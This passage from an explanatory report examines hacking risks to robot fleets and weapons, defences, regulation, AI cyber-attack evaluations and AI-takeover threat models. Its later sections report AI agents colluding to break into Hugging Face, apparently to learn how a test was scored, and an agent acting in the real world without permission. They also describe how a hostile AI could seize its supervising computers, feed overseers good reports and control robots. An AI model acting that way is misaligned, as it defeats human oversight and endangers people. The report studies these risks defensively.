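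On-board guidance, such as the Auterion kits, removes part of that dependence. Kateryna Bondar, a researcher at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, estimated in 2025 that this kind of autonomy raises the share of drones that hit their target from 10–20% to 70–80%. The figures are rough, and drones also miss for reasons other than jamming.

The objection therefore holds for an attack on a drone's link during a flight, which usually lasts less than an hour and requires almost nothing from outside. But a delivery robot or robotaxi works for years. It can finish a trip offline, but it needs new orders within hours, and eventually repairs and new software. An attacker can reach it through any of these.

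### Ways into an offline machine

Even a machine that works offline has to get its software from somewhere. Russian drones with the 1001 firmware could fly without its developers' servers, but soldiers needed those servers to prepare new drones. Attackers can also use maintenance equipment. GAO's *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2018) notes that USB devices and compact discs can give attackers access to weapons behind an air gap, and Stuxnet probably crossed one on a USB stick. A laptop that a technician connects to every robot in a depot is also a shared computer, though malware would spread slowly that way.

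An army can also pick up malicious code by reusing enemy equipment. In April 2025 Forbes reported that some Ukrainian drones carried malicious code meant for Russians who captured them. The code could damage a computer's USB port, block reprogramming or reveal the location of whoever flew the drone again. The claims came from social media and are hard to check.

An attacker can use suppliers' parts to sabotage equipment, even if its owner chose it because it is hard to hack. Members of Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed group, used pagers because smartphones are easier to track. In September 2024 thousands of the pagers exploded because Israel had built explosives into them and sold them through intermediary companies. An attacker could supply hidden code or a doctored chip in the same way. Olejnik's *The Risk of Cyberattacks on Weapons Systems* quotes a US advisory panel on incidents that "may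 have been unsuccessful attacks on critical weapons systems via malicious insertion", though nobody has confirmed them publicly.

Code planted in advance needs no connection when it acts. In 2022, several trains made by the Polish company Newag would not start after maintenance at an independent workshop. The workshop hired researchers, who reported that the trains' software contained the coordinates of competing workshops and locked a train after it had stood at one of them for about ten days. Some trains had a lock that depended on the date. These locks needed only a satellite position or a clock. Newag denies planting the code and has sued the researchers.

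In the cost formula, working offline mainly raises F, the cost of getting in, and slows the attack. Working offline also raises m, the extra cost per machine, if the attacker has to carry code to each machine, but not if the machines leave the factory with the code already in their software.

### How well does isolation protect weapons?

Armed forces rely on isolation more than most owners do, and people disagree about how much it helps. For its 2018 report, GAO read test reports on US weapons from 2012 to 2017 and interviewed staff from nine weapons programmes. Test teams had found mission-critical flaws in nearly all the weapons they tested. Two testers got into one weapon system in an hour and took full control of it in a day. Another team guessed an administrator's password in nine seconds. Some weapons still had their factory passwords, which test teams looked up on the internet.

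In some tests, merely scanning a system shut down parts of it, and one team had to stop a test for safety reasons. Another team rebooted a weapon system, which briefly left it unable to do its job. The operators did not suspect an attack because the system often crashed anyway.

According to GAO, a weapon with no direct internet connection still has less obvious openings, such as radio and radar receivers, and may connect to an electrical system that is itself on the internet. Some programme officials had told GAO that weapons were safer than other systems because they typically had no direct connection. In *An Entire Generation of American Weapons Is Wide Open to Hackers* (2018), GAO's Cristina Chaplain told The Intercept that they believed weapons were "almost secure just by virtue of that". The Pentagon's testing office, DOT&E, later reported that relatively simple cyberattacks sent by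 radio caused critical disruptions to missions in fiscal 2023.

The opposing view has some support outside the Pentagon. Olejnik accepts that weapons almost certainly contain serious flaws but thinks attackers would struggle to keep reliable access to an isolated system for long enough to prepare an attack. He quotes a report from Saint-Cyr, the French military academy, which says weapons give attackers very few openings because they have limited connections and use "atypical technologies". An attacker who knows Windows and Linux would have to learn an unfamiliar system, probably without a copy to practise on.

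These positions conflict less than they first appear to, because GAO's evidence is mostly about what testers could do to weapons, while Olejnik's argument is mostly about whether an enemy could get the access needed to do the same. One weapon in GAO's sample kept out remote users but failed against insiders and people with physical access. If that is common, an enemy would need a spy, a corrupted part or a radio signal, and could not easily repeat the attack on every weapon of that type.

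The test results could also overstate or understate the risk. Makers may fix a flaw before a weapon enters service, and outsiders cannot check because GAO did not name the weapons. But GAO thought the known flaws were probably a small fraction of the total, because the tests were short and did not imitate the most capable attackers. There is little evidence from combat. Schneier and Wheeler cite a suspected cyberattack that blinded Syrian air defences before an Israeli raid in 2007, but its details have never been confirmed publicly.

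#### Later findings

GAO's *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2021) found that the programmes it reviewed were doing or planning more security testing during development than earlier programmes had. But three of the five had no cybersecurity requirements when the Pentagon awarded the contract, according to Defense Daily. GAO pointed out that contractors only have to deliver what the contract says.

In the most recent assessments, DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) judged that six of 12 systems could survive enemy action, four could not and two partly could. Cyber vulnerabilities were the main reason for the failures. Only 30% of systems passed in the previous nine years, but 12 systems are too few to show a trend, and the assessments also cover missiles, jamming and other threats. The office says its cyber testers were not allowed to test some networks and subsystems.

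GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) found that staff cuts ordered in May 2025 left DOT&E less able to oversee the 173 weapons programmes on its list, and that some staff had to cover weapons outside their expertise. The list had 237 to 266 programmes from fiscal 2021 to 2024, according to Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). Some of the programmes no longer listed had finished testing, merged or ended. GAO did not find a weapon that reached troops with an undetected flaw because of the cuts, but such a flaw would be hard to find.

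### What each defence stops, costs and misses

Most owners cannot keep their machines offline, so they need defences that work on connected machines. Sabouri finds that protections for the communication links of four-legged robots are already in use, but defences against attacks on their sensors and operators are still largely experimental.

A maker can give every machine its own passwords and keys. An attacker who takes apart one robot then finds none that work on another, which would have blocked the route from one Hookii lawnmower to the rest. Boston Dynamics does this with its four-legged robot Spot, according to Sabouri. The maker has to create a key for each robot in the factory, keep records and replace keys after repairs. Separate keys fail if the server accepts any genuine key for any machine, as DJI's server did with its vacuums.

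#### Signed updates with divided keys

If a manufacturer stores the secret key for signing updates on its update server, an attacker who takes over the server can sign anything. Uptane, a free design for car updates that American researchers released in 2017, avoids this by dividing the work between two servers.

One server holds a list of all the software the maker has approved. Staff sign the list with keys they keep offline, for instance on a device in a safe. The other server, the director, is always online and signs instructions telling each car what to install. A car that makes the full check installs software only if the director's instructions match the approved list. An attacker who captures the director can therefore install only approved software on such a car, but could still withhold a fix or send approved programs that do not work together. The maker can add protection by requiring,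 say, two of three managers to sign the list.

This can delay urgent fixes, because the maker cannot release one until enough key holders are available. Some small computers in a car have too little memory for the full check and may verify only the director's signature. Uptane also cannot help if malicious code is already in an update before anyone signs it. In 2019 Russian intelligence officers broke into SolarWinds, an American software company, and later altered its network-management program while the company was building it. SolarWinds signed and released the altered program in 2020, and up to 18,000 customers installed it.

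#### Staged rollout

When a maker sends an update to a few machines first, the damage from a bad update depends on how soon staff notice the fault. Suppose the maker has 10,000 robots, updates 1% of them on the first day, brings the total to 10% on the second and updates the rest on the third. If staff notice a fault before the second stage, the maker loses 100 robots. If they notice it between the second and third stages, it loses 1,000. If it loses 100, q is 0.01, and with the invented costs from earlier the attack would break even at 50,000 machines, five times the size of this fleet.

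Updating 100 robots a day before the other 9,900 does little harm when the update adds a feature, but more when it fixes an urgent security flaw, because the 9,900 keep the flaw for another day. Staff may also miss a fault in the update. If only one updated robot in 200 misbehaves on the first day, the chance that at least one of the first 100 will is 1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰, or about 39%. An attacker who programs malicious code to wait a week before acting will probably get it onto all 10,000.

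The rule also has to cover everything the server can send. Before its faulty update in July 2024, CrowdStrike let customers delay new versions of its program, but the setting did not apply to the file of detection rules that crashed their computers. The company later began releasing those files in stages too.

#### Separate networks

Dividing a network stops an attacker who enters through a minor system from reaching an important one. According to GAO, attackers broke into the American retailer Target in 2013 through a heating and refrigeration contractor, and reached the payment system because both were on the same network. A robot operator could keep its office computers on a separate network from the servers that command the fleet, or install a one-way link that sends out the robots' positions but lets no commands in.

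Separation slows ordinary work because staff can no longer copy data freely between systems, and people who find this inconvenient tend to add connections. Separation also fails if every device inside the protected network can contact every other device, as on the private mobile network in Poland.

The same problem exists inside a machine. Responsible Statecraft's *What happens if the robot army is defeated?* uses the 2023 crash of an F-35 fighter in South Carolina as a warning. One electrical event knocked out the plane's radios, transponder, navigation and helmet display. The crash illustrates how failures can spread between connected parts, but since nobody has attributed it to an attack, it doesn't show how easily an attacker could cause such a failure.

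#### Varied software

Aircraft makers pay for different computer designs where a shared fault could kill everyone on board. The Airbus A320 has two types of flight-control computer from different manufacturers, with different processors and software, so one bug should not disable both. This is a stronger measure than splitting a fleet between two systems, the option discussed in the monoculture debate, because each aircraft has both. It is expensive because engineers have to write, test and maintain two versions.

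Separate teams may still make the same mistakes. In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson published an experiment in which 27 programmers independently wrote the same program. In a million test runs, several versions failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if the errors were unrelated. The experiment studied accidental bugs, but an attacker could also exploit shared mistakes.

#### Manual control and spare machines

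An attack does less damage if people can run the machinery by hand, even when every other defence fails. Norsk Hydro, a Norwegian aluminium company, switched some of its plants to manual operation after a ransomware attack in March 2019. It paid no ransom, but the attack cost it roughly $70 million. Manual operation requires staff who remember how to do the work and machines that still have manual controls. A firefighter can use the steering wheel to drive a stalled Waymo car, but Amazon's Zoox robotaxis have no steering wheel.

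An operator can also keep spare machines switched off and disconnected from the update server. An operator that needs 10,000 machines would have to buy 5% more to keep 500 spares. The spares would survive a malicious update, but they would also miss genuine fixes. If the operator connected them before fixing the vulnerability, the attacker could disable them as well.

Jackson (2026) makes a general case for this kind of spending in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*. He draws on the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued that accidents are inevitable in complex systems whose parts depend closely on each other, and that people struggle to respond when there is little spare time or capacity. Jackson writes about AI use across whole economies and offers no figures for robot fleets. Responsible Statecraft applies similar reasoning to armies and argues that troops must be able to fight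 without their networks.

### Two conflicts in the design

#### One route for repairs and attacks

A maker that can update machines remotely can fix a flaw in all of them within hours, but an attacker who captures the update system can reach them all the same way. Without remote updates, someone has to visit each machine. If each visit takes half an hour, updating 10,000 machines takes 5,000 hours, or five weeks for 25 technicians working 40 hours a week. Until the technicians reach a machine, it still has the flaw.

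Security flaws in weapons can be slow to fix. GAO describes a programme that was supposed to install fixes within 21 days but could need months to test one fully. Some weapons can receive new software only at particular locations. Before one test, the programme had corrected only one of the 20 flaws found in an earlier assessment, and the testers took control through flaws that had not been fixed.

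For most civilian fleets, remote updates are probably worth the risk, because researchers keep finding flaws and attackers rarely capture update servers. A maker can reduce the risk by storing a basic copy of the software on a chip that remote commands cannot change. A robot that receives a bad update can then restart from that copy without anyone visiting it. Changing the basic copy would require a key or switch on the robot itself. This protection depends on people using the key or switch properly, and staff at the Saudi plant hit by the Triton malware did not.

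#### Whether to stop when the connection fails

A designer also has to decide what a machine does when it loses contact. If it stops, anyone who cuts the connection can disable the whole fleet. If it carries on, the operator may be unable to stop it when it misbehaves.

Sabouri rates recovery from failure as trivial for machines on wheels, complex for four-legged robots and impossible for drones. If a four-legged robot relies on remote commands for its balance, a delay of 50 milliseconds can make it miss a step on the stairs and fall. Such machines need enough on-board control to reach a safe state by themselves.

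Time-limited permits offer a compromise between letting robots work offline and being able to stop them. Suppose each robot can work only while it has a valid permit, and the operator's server signs a new 24-hour permit every few minutes. If an attacker takes down the server, the operator has almost a day to restore it before the robots stop. But if a robot ignores a command to stop, withholding new permits could take almost a day to stop it. One-hour permits would stop the robot sooner but give the operator only an hour to restore the server. Each robot also needs a separate chip that cuts power to the motors when the permit expires, because an attacker who controls the robot's main computer could make it ignore the expiry time.

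A California law that took effect in July 2026 strengthens outside control of driverless cars. Emergency services can send a driverless-car company a message marking an area as closed, and the company has two minutes to direct its cars to leave or avoid it. This could have helped ambulances during the San Francisco blackout. But anyone who could forge such a message might clear a district of robotaxis without hacking any of the cars.

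### The rules in late 2026

Governments regulate these machines by type, so a car, a lawnmower and a military drone come under different rules or none.

| Rule | What it covers | Main requirement | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 155 | Cars, vans, trucks and buses in the EU, Japan and other countries that apply it | Maker manages cyber risks for the vehicle's whole life | No specific defences required, and US not included |
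| UN Regulation 156 | Vehicles in countries that apply it | Maker protects updates, and a failed update leaves the vehicle safe | Same countries missing |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Most connected products sold in the EU, including home robots | Makers report exploited flaws, since 11 September 2026 | Most design requirements start on 11 December 2027 |
| US connected-vehicle rule | New passenger vehicles | No Chinese or Russian connectivity or self-driving software, from model year 2027 | Looks at origin, not quality |
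| US drone restrictions | New models of foreign-made drone | No radio approval, and so no sale, without an exemption | Models approved earlier remain legal |

UN Regulation 155 has applied to all new cars in the EU since July 2024. A maker needs a certificate, valid for up to three years, showing that it can find and manage cyber risks from design until the cars are off the road. It also has to report to the authorities at least once a year. Because of the rule, Porsche stopped selling its petrol Macan in the EU in 2024 instead of redesigning it. But a maker can comply without divided keys or staged rollout. The approval also applies to the vehicle's maker, so it may not cover a separate company that runs a fleet and its remote assistance. China does not apply the UN regulations but has similar national standards.

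The Cyber Resilience Act covers robots like Hookii's and Unitree's when companies sell them in the EU. A maker that learns that attackers are exploiting a flaw must send a warning within 24 hours and a fuller notice within 72, and must file a final report within 14 days of having a fix. These rules also apply to products already on the market. Dozens of security experts objected in 2023 that early reporting would give governments a store of unfixed flaws that attackers would want to steal.

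From December 2027, makers will also have to sell products without known exploitable flaws and normally supply security fixes for at least five years. Products will generally have to install these fixes automatically unless the owner turns off automatic updates, so the EU largely favours remote updates. The law also covers servers that a product needs to work, which would include the kind of message server that exposed Hookii's mowers. It excludes vehicles with their own approval rules, certified aircraft and products made only for defence.

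The American rules mostly address the danger that a foreign government might order a company to misuse its access. They would not stop a car with American software from accepting unsigned updates, and the Jeep that Miller and Valasek took over was an American car. The ban on Chinese and Russian connectivity hardware starts only with model year 2030. In December 2025 the Federal Communications Commission, which approves radio equipment, restricted foreign-made drones, but people can keep flying the ones they already own.

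The United States has no general federal law on the cybersecurity of civilian robots. Since 2020, California has required connected devices to have reasonable security, such as a unique factory password for each device or a prompt to set a new one. Such a password would protect the individual robot, but not a server that commands the fleet and still uses a default password.

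## What changes when an AI is the attacker, or the target?

Skilled labour makes up most of F, the fixed cost of a network attack. The Russian group Sandworm worked for 19 months before it first cut power in Ukraine. Sulmeyer (2026) argues in *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack* that cyberattacks have rarely had broad, lasting effects because attackers struggled to predict the results, work within secrecy rules and assemble enough experts. He expects AI mainly to make up for the shortage of experts. An AI attacker could therefore have a much lower F but still misjudge what a command will do to a machine, as Sandworm did in 2016.

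### What AI models have done in tests

The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, tests AI models by having them attack simulated networks. One simulation, The Last Ones, imitates a company's network. The attack takes 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over completely, and AISI estimates that it would take people about 20 hours. Cooling Tower is a 7-step attack on an industrial control system, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. Zero Energy is a newer, better-protected company network.

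| Simulation | Model | Reported in 2026 | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview | April | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | May | 6 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | May | 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview | April | None |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | May | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | December | None |
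| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | December | 11 of 11 completed |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | December | 12 of 12 |

Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish The Last Ones. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that it completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps per attempt, compared with 16 for the next best model. It failed at Cooling Tower because it got stuck on the ordinary office computers, so AISI could not tell how well it would have handled the machinery controls. A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version had completed both simulations.

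Ten attempts give only a rough estimate of a model's success rate. A model that succeeds in 3 of them could have a true rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. But an attacker who can keep trying does not need a high rate. At 30% per attempt, ten independent attempts give a 97% chance of at least one success.

That calculation holds only if nobody notices the failures. The Last Ones and Cooling Tower had no active defenders, and setting off alerts carried no penalty for the models. If defenders caught half of the failed attempts and permanently shut out any attacker they caught, the chance of eventual success would fall to about 46%, even with unlimited attempts.

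AISI also estimates the length of the tasks that models can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long a human expert would take. In February 2026 it found that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, nearly a sixfold increase a year. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded that trend. But AISI has only six tasks of eight hours or more, and both models complete nearly all of them, so it cannot determine their upper limit.

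#### Zero Energy

Zero Energy is the most realistic of the three simulations. SpecterOps, an American security company, helped AISI build it, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its design. Unlike The Last Ones, it has no route left open on purpose. AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would get through it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

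OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all twelve runs. The median run took about 15 hours and cost $168 in computing, and the fastest took 5 hours and 18 minutes. This result is compatible with a true success rate as low as 78%, but luck cannot explain the difference from the older GPT-5.6 Sol, which never succeeded.

Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists what the test left out. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards. The network ran automated security software, but it had no person or AI responding to intrusions, no real users, and none of the old, half-forgotten equipment that most companies own. AISI had turned off a Windows feature that protects stored passwords because it did not work well in the simulation. By mistake, the router let the models reach internal services directly. Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest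 cybersecurity simulation*, quotes AISI as saying that the models therefore began from "a position of assumed compromise", though they had no login.

The NCSC nevertheless thinks the simulated network was probably more secure than many real ones. According to ENTER.CO's *Ciberataques con inteligencia artificial*, the NCSC thinks it possible, perhaps likely, that the newest models could break into some British companies' networks, though defenders who reacted in time could detect the attacks.

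By 1 September 2026, OpenAI had rated GPT-6 Astra as Critical in cyber capability, a rating it announced in *Path to Astra*. Astra was the first of its models at that level. Under the 2025 version of OpenAI's rules, a model reached this level if, for example, it could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help. According to ENTER.CO, AISI considers the Zero Energy results consistent with the rating.

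#### From a test to a robot fleet

If an attacker could get into a robot operator's servers for a total of $20,000, instead of the hypothetical $2 million in the original example, the attack would break even at about 10 machines. The $168 for Zero Energy makes $20,000 look high, but the $168 covers only computing time, on a network that AISI had put within the model's reach. A real attacker would also need a capable model without safeguards, initial access to the network, and knowledge of how the fleet works. None of the three simulations models a robot fleet, and only Cooling Tower involves machinery.

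The attacker may soon have access to a suitable model. The NCSC estimates that open models, which anyone can download and run, are four to six months behind the best models. It expects some open models to match Astra during 2027.

#### Hundreds of agents at once

The largest known AI intrusion outside a simulation happened in July 2026, while OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of its agents, AI programs that carry out tasks on their own. The agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an American non-profit that evaluates AI, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. The attack seemed aimed mainly at finding out how the test was scored.

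Few hacking groups could put 700 people on one target, so the case is good evidence of scale. The agents attacked a company's computers, not machinery, so it is not evidence of physical effects. In August, AISI reported that an agent in one of its tests had also acted in the real world without permission. AISI could not be certain when the agent understood that its actions were real.

### Defenders can use the same models

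A robot maker can use an AI model to search its own software for flaws before anybody else does. The maker has the original code and spare robots to test on, and it can change the product, whereas most attackers work from outside. In August 2025, DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, held the final of a contest in which automated systems searched widely used free software for flaws. The systems found 54 flaws planted by the organisers and fixed 43 of them, at an average cost of about $152 per task. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted.

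A maker can greatly reduce an attacker's chance of finding a flaw by searching for flaws repeatedly. Suppose a robot's software has 20 serious flaws, and each search with an AI model has a 90% chance of finding any given flaw. A maker that searches once and fixes what it finds will leave about two. If searches are independent, an attacker with the same model then has roughly an 85% chance of finding at least one of those. That chance falls to about 17% if the maker searches twice. Two searches with the same model probably miss many of the same flaws, which would help the maker even more.

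The advantage lasts only if the fixes reach the robots, and AI cannot shorten the wait if a company ignores reports of flaws, as Hypershell did. After the Zero Energy results, the NCSC advised organisations to deal with flaws within hours, not days, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. Moving that fast conflicts with staged rollout, so a maker may have to choose between leaving open a flaw that an AI could exploit the same day and rushing out an update that might itself stop the fleet.

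The NCSC also recommends monitoring systems continuously, being able to isolate and restore them, and taking offline any old equipment that staff cannot update or monitor. AI tools could do some of the monitoring. *Facing the Artificial Intelligence–Cyber Nexus* (Hodgson, Horton and Malone, 2025) recommends using AI responsibly in cyber defence. Care is needed partly because a defensive AI with authority to isolate or restart the whole fleet would be as useful to an attacker as the update server.

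### Why an AI might take the computers first

An AI could also attack for its own reasons. Carl Shulman, who studies the risks of advanced AI, described how this might happen in *Carl Shulman (Pt 2)*, a 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He argued that if an AI's robots began shooting people while its developers were still in control, the developers would train it to stop, so they must have lost control before such an attack.

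That control consists of software that trains the AI, examines it and limits its actions, and an AI that took over the computers running this software could change any of it. Shulman argues that people might then keep receiving good reports while they built more data centres and robots for the AI. They would discover the problem when they gave an order to their largely automated military and "the order is not obeyed".

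Shulman also argues that an AI starting with little equipment will prefer methods that depend mostly on knowledge, such as hacking. Such an AI might have a very low F in the cost formula but no soldiers, so it could hardly overpower machines one by one.

In 2022, Holden Karnofsky, who then ran the charitable foundation Open Philanthropy, made a broader argument in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a post on his blog Cold Takes. He thinks AIs could defeat humanity without being smarter than people, because there could be so many of them. He estimated that whoever trained the first human-level model could use the same computing power to run several hundred million copies for a year, which is more than 100 times the personnel of the US armed forces.

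Karnofsky suggests that such AIs might infiltrate computers worldwide until they could "disable or control most others' equipment", or work with people to make robots with hidden back doors. He also lists building weapons and recruiting human allies, so his conclusion does not depend on hacking robots.

The claim that an AI would take the computers first and the machines afterwards depends on several premises.

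| Premise | Evidence for it | Reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| AIs want control and work together | About 700 agents joined the Hugging Face attack | They seemed to be interested in a test's scoring, not in power |
| They can break into the computers that supervise them | Two models got through Zero Energy in every completed run | Nobody was defending it |
| People do not notice in time | Intruders spent months in Polish and Ukrainian energy networks | Hugging Face disclosed its intrusion within days |
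| Robots obey whoever controls the servers | Viasat's modems and Hookii's mowers accepted central commands | Some robots check commands on board |
| There are enough robots to matter | Amazon has a million in its warehouses | They cannot leave the warehouse or run a power station |

Shulman and Karnofsky both assume hostile AIs for the sake of argument and consider what such AIs could do, not whether they will exist. The five premises are not independent, since an AI that could break into well-protected servers would probably also be good at avoiding notice. The chance that all five are true could therefore be much higher than the figure of about 3% that would result if each had an independent 50% chance.

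The weakest premise today is that an AI would have enough robots. No AI could use today's delivery robots and robotaxis to keep its own data centres supplied. Shulman's scenario takes place after a rapid build-up of robot factories and automated armies, driven by countries that fear falling behind their rivals. We can't tell from today's fleets whether that build-up will happen.

The premise about servers, however, may be unnecessary. If robots run copies of the hostile AI as their on-board model, it controls them from the day they leave the factory and does not need to hack them.

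People could also try to unplug the servers. Shulman accepts that people could physically destroy the servers until the AI had its own secure base or controlled human society. Karnofsky agrees that this risk would make things harder for AIs, but he expects a large population of them to find property and servers that people could not easily shut down, for instance with help from human allies. He calls the details speculative.

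### Could people stop an AI's robots in the same way?

An AI that runs a robot fleet depends on shared computers too. The maker can send the robots a command to stop if it still holds the keys to the update server, as somebody did with the stolen tractors in Melitopol. If the AI has taken over the server, people have to break into it or cut it off, which makes them the attackers in the cost formula.

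In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (2025), Vermeer, a physical scientist at RAND, considers a much worse case, in which an AI has spread around the world, or soon will, and poses an imminent threat of catastrophe. He looks only at measures with worldwide reach that the United States might take quickly and alone.

#### An electromagnetic pulse

Nuclear weapons exploded high above the Earth create a pulse that induces voltages in wires. At its peak of 50,000 volts per metre, the pulse would put 500 volts on an antenna one centimetre long, which could permanently damage small electronic parts. But the pulse from each explosion exceeds 75% of that peak over only about 100,000 square kilometres. Vermeer estimates that covering an area the size of the contiguous United States would take 50 to 100 explosions, and covering a tenth of the world's land about 150.

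Even then, nobody knows how much equipment would fail. A building with metal walls and no windows reduces the field inside about tenfold, and data centres may have similar protection. Long wires pick up more energy than short ones, so a battery-powered robot might survive a pulse that destroyed the grid it charges from.

People would lose electricity and communications, which could do them enormous harm, and the AI might still carry on with shielded robots or restore itself from backups. Other nuclear powers could also mistake the explosions for a first strike and retaliate. Vermeer concludes that the pulse may not be a viable option. He thinks people would do better to cut the power to the data centres the AI is using, if they know which ones those are.

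#### Shutting down the internet

A shutdown would aim to stop the AI from copying itself to new computers and coordinating its copies. One way to do this is to disable the directory that translates website names into numerical addresses. Twelve organisations run its central servers, nine of them American, so the United States might be able to act quickly. But other computers keep their own copies of the directory, so most lookups would keep working for about a day. The AI could also bypass the directory by using numerical addresses directly.

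Stopping the systems that choose routes for internet traffic would be more thorough, but the United States would have to control most of the world's largest network companies, many of them foreign. Physically disconnecting the network would be even harder. Vermeer counts over 1,000 exchange points and more than 600 undersea cables, some still planned. Disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchanges and key groups of cables would probably disrupt most traffic, but satellites and companies' private cables would remain.

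A shutdown would severely disrupt banks, emergency services and the control of utilities, but would only contain the AI. People would then have to remove it from infected computers without using the internet to coordinate. Sites that disconnected their email during the Morris worm outbreak had the same problem. Robots with an on-board AI model could also keep working for a while without a connection.

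#### Sending another AI

Vermeer's last option is to release specialised AI tools. One kind, which he calls "digital vermin", would copy itself onto computers and use up the computing power that the hostile AI needs. The other would hunt down and delete the AI. Both would do less damage than a pulse or a shutdown if they worked, and Vermeer thinks they are more likely to be effective, but neither exists.

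A hunting AI would have to match the hostile AI's abilities while staying under human control, and Vermeer suspects that it may be impossible to do both. It might have an advantage in computing power, because its owners could give it whole data centres, while the hostile AI would have to steal computing power from scattered devices.

Vermeer concludes that no existing technical tool is likely to work reliably against an AI that has spread worldwide, so governments should concentrate on prevention and plan together before a crisis. Stopping one fleet of robots is a much smaller task that might require disabling only a few servers in known places. Vermeer deliberately leaves out such local measures.

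### What officials did in a rehearsal

RAND has also tested how people might respond. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of an exercise called Robot Insurgency. Fifty participants, 17 of them current or former US officials and the rest analysts, played members of the National Security Council in two-hour sessions.

The players first learned that a huge cyberattack on driverless vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. Nobody knew who was responsible. If China had attacked, the players wanted to prepare for a conflict in the Taiwan Strait, but if the attacker was an AI out of human control, they wanted China's help to lock down networks.

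A week later in the story, the four groups learned that AI agents had carried out the attack, were spreading through computers worldwide and taking control of factories. All four wanted to shut down the affected machines and strike back at the AI. Their suggestions ranged from isolating one infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons.

The players doubted that the government could carry out the shutdown. It did not know which machines were vulnerable, and it would need help from their manufacturers, some of which were abroad. A remote off switch might also fail if the AI had already taken over the machine, so some players wanted switches built into the hardware. Some suggested asking the public to destroy dangerous machines, but others objected that people might wreck equipment needed for the response.

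This is good evidence that experienced officials have no ready plan for stopping many kinds of machine at once. It is weaker evidence that the task is impossible, because the exercise's designers decided in advance that the AI would spread everywhere. Smith and colleagues also did not test whether any of the proposed measures would work.

### Comparing the two sides

The table assumes that an AI already controls a fleet of robots and people are trying to stop it.

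| | People | The AI |
|---|---|---|
| Finding flaws | Fast with AI tools, if they can trust them | Fast, with many copies searching at once |
| Repairing systems | Hours to months, often after tests and approvals | Possibly minutes or hours, but longer if a repair needs hands |
| Dependence on the network | Heavy for money, supplies and communication | Heavy for coordinating copies, and for robots without an on-board model |
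| Working offline | Slower, but possible for a long time | Possible for some robots until they need power or parts |
| Physical access | Can reach data centres, power lines and stopped robots | Has only its robots and any people who help it |

People and the AI could be about equally good at finding flaws if both use similar models. But in Shulman's scenario, the hostile AIs include the ones people would turn to for help, so people would be searching for flaws by hand against an opponent that could work through Zero Energy in an afternoon. Having AI tools that the opponent has not compromised may therefore matter more than having the best ones.

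The speed of repairs also affects whether people could keep the robots stopped. If an AI recovered from each attack in 3 hours, instead of the 3 days assumed earlier, keeping its fleet down for 60 days would take 480 attacks instead of 20. At $10 per machine each time, those attacks would cost $4,800 per machine, more than the $2,000 they would save in force, so they wouldn't be worthwhile against a fleet of any size.

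But people may need to stop the robots only once. While the robots stand still for three hours, soldiers could remove the batteries. The soldiers would again have to deal with the machines one at a time, but a robot that cannot run or shoot back is much easier to disable. The AI has no equally easy follow-up, because people can still move when their computers are switched off.

A long network failure would hurt both people and AIs. People had working economies before the internet and could partly return to older methods, though many would probably suffer or die in the meantime. An AI cannot run without computers and electricity, so it would need robots that could keep power stations and data centres working. Robots cannot yet do this without people, which gives people a strong advantage. People would lose that advantage if AIs could maintain their own infrastructure, as Vermeer assumes.

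### Could stronger infrastructure contain a hostile AI?

Some people hope to make the world's computers so secure that even a hostile AI could do little harm. *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, discusses a RAND paper that is optimistic about protecting American infrastructure from a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any person. The post's author thinks this would be difficult, but points out that success would also protect against people, stop a hostile state or one AI company trying to seize power, and make freely available models less dangerous.

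In Lohn's model of layered defences, five attempts against ten layers that each fail 43% of the time have about a 0.1% chance of getting through. If a more capable AI could defeat each layer 80% of the time, its chance of getting through the same ten layers in five attempts would be about 43%. The defender would need 38 independent layers to bring that back down to 0.1%, and no robot operator is likely to have that many. Defenders would do better to use AI to strengthen each layer so that it fails less often.

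A country would also have to protect old and neglected equipment, such as factory controllers that still have their default passwords. The NCSC acknowledges that its advice is not new. The tools and standards already exist, but many organisations have not used them. Better computers also do not protect against an AI that bribes or threatens the people who run them, and both Shulman and Karnofsky expect it to recruit human help.

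*Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure* (2025) covers AI agents that armed forces build to plan and carry out cyberattacks on their own, and warns that their makers could lose control of them. It proposes non-digital fallbacks as well as defensive AI and political measures. Such fallbacks are more suitable for pumps that staff can work by hand than for delivery robots, whose owner can only keep another way to make the deliveries.
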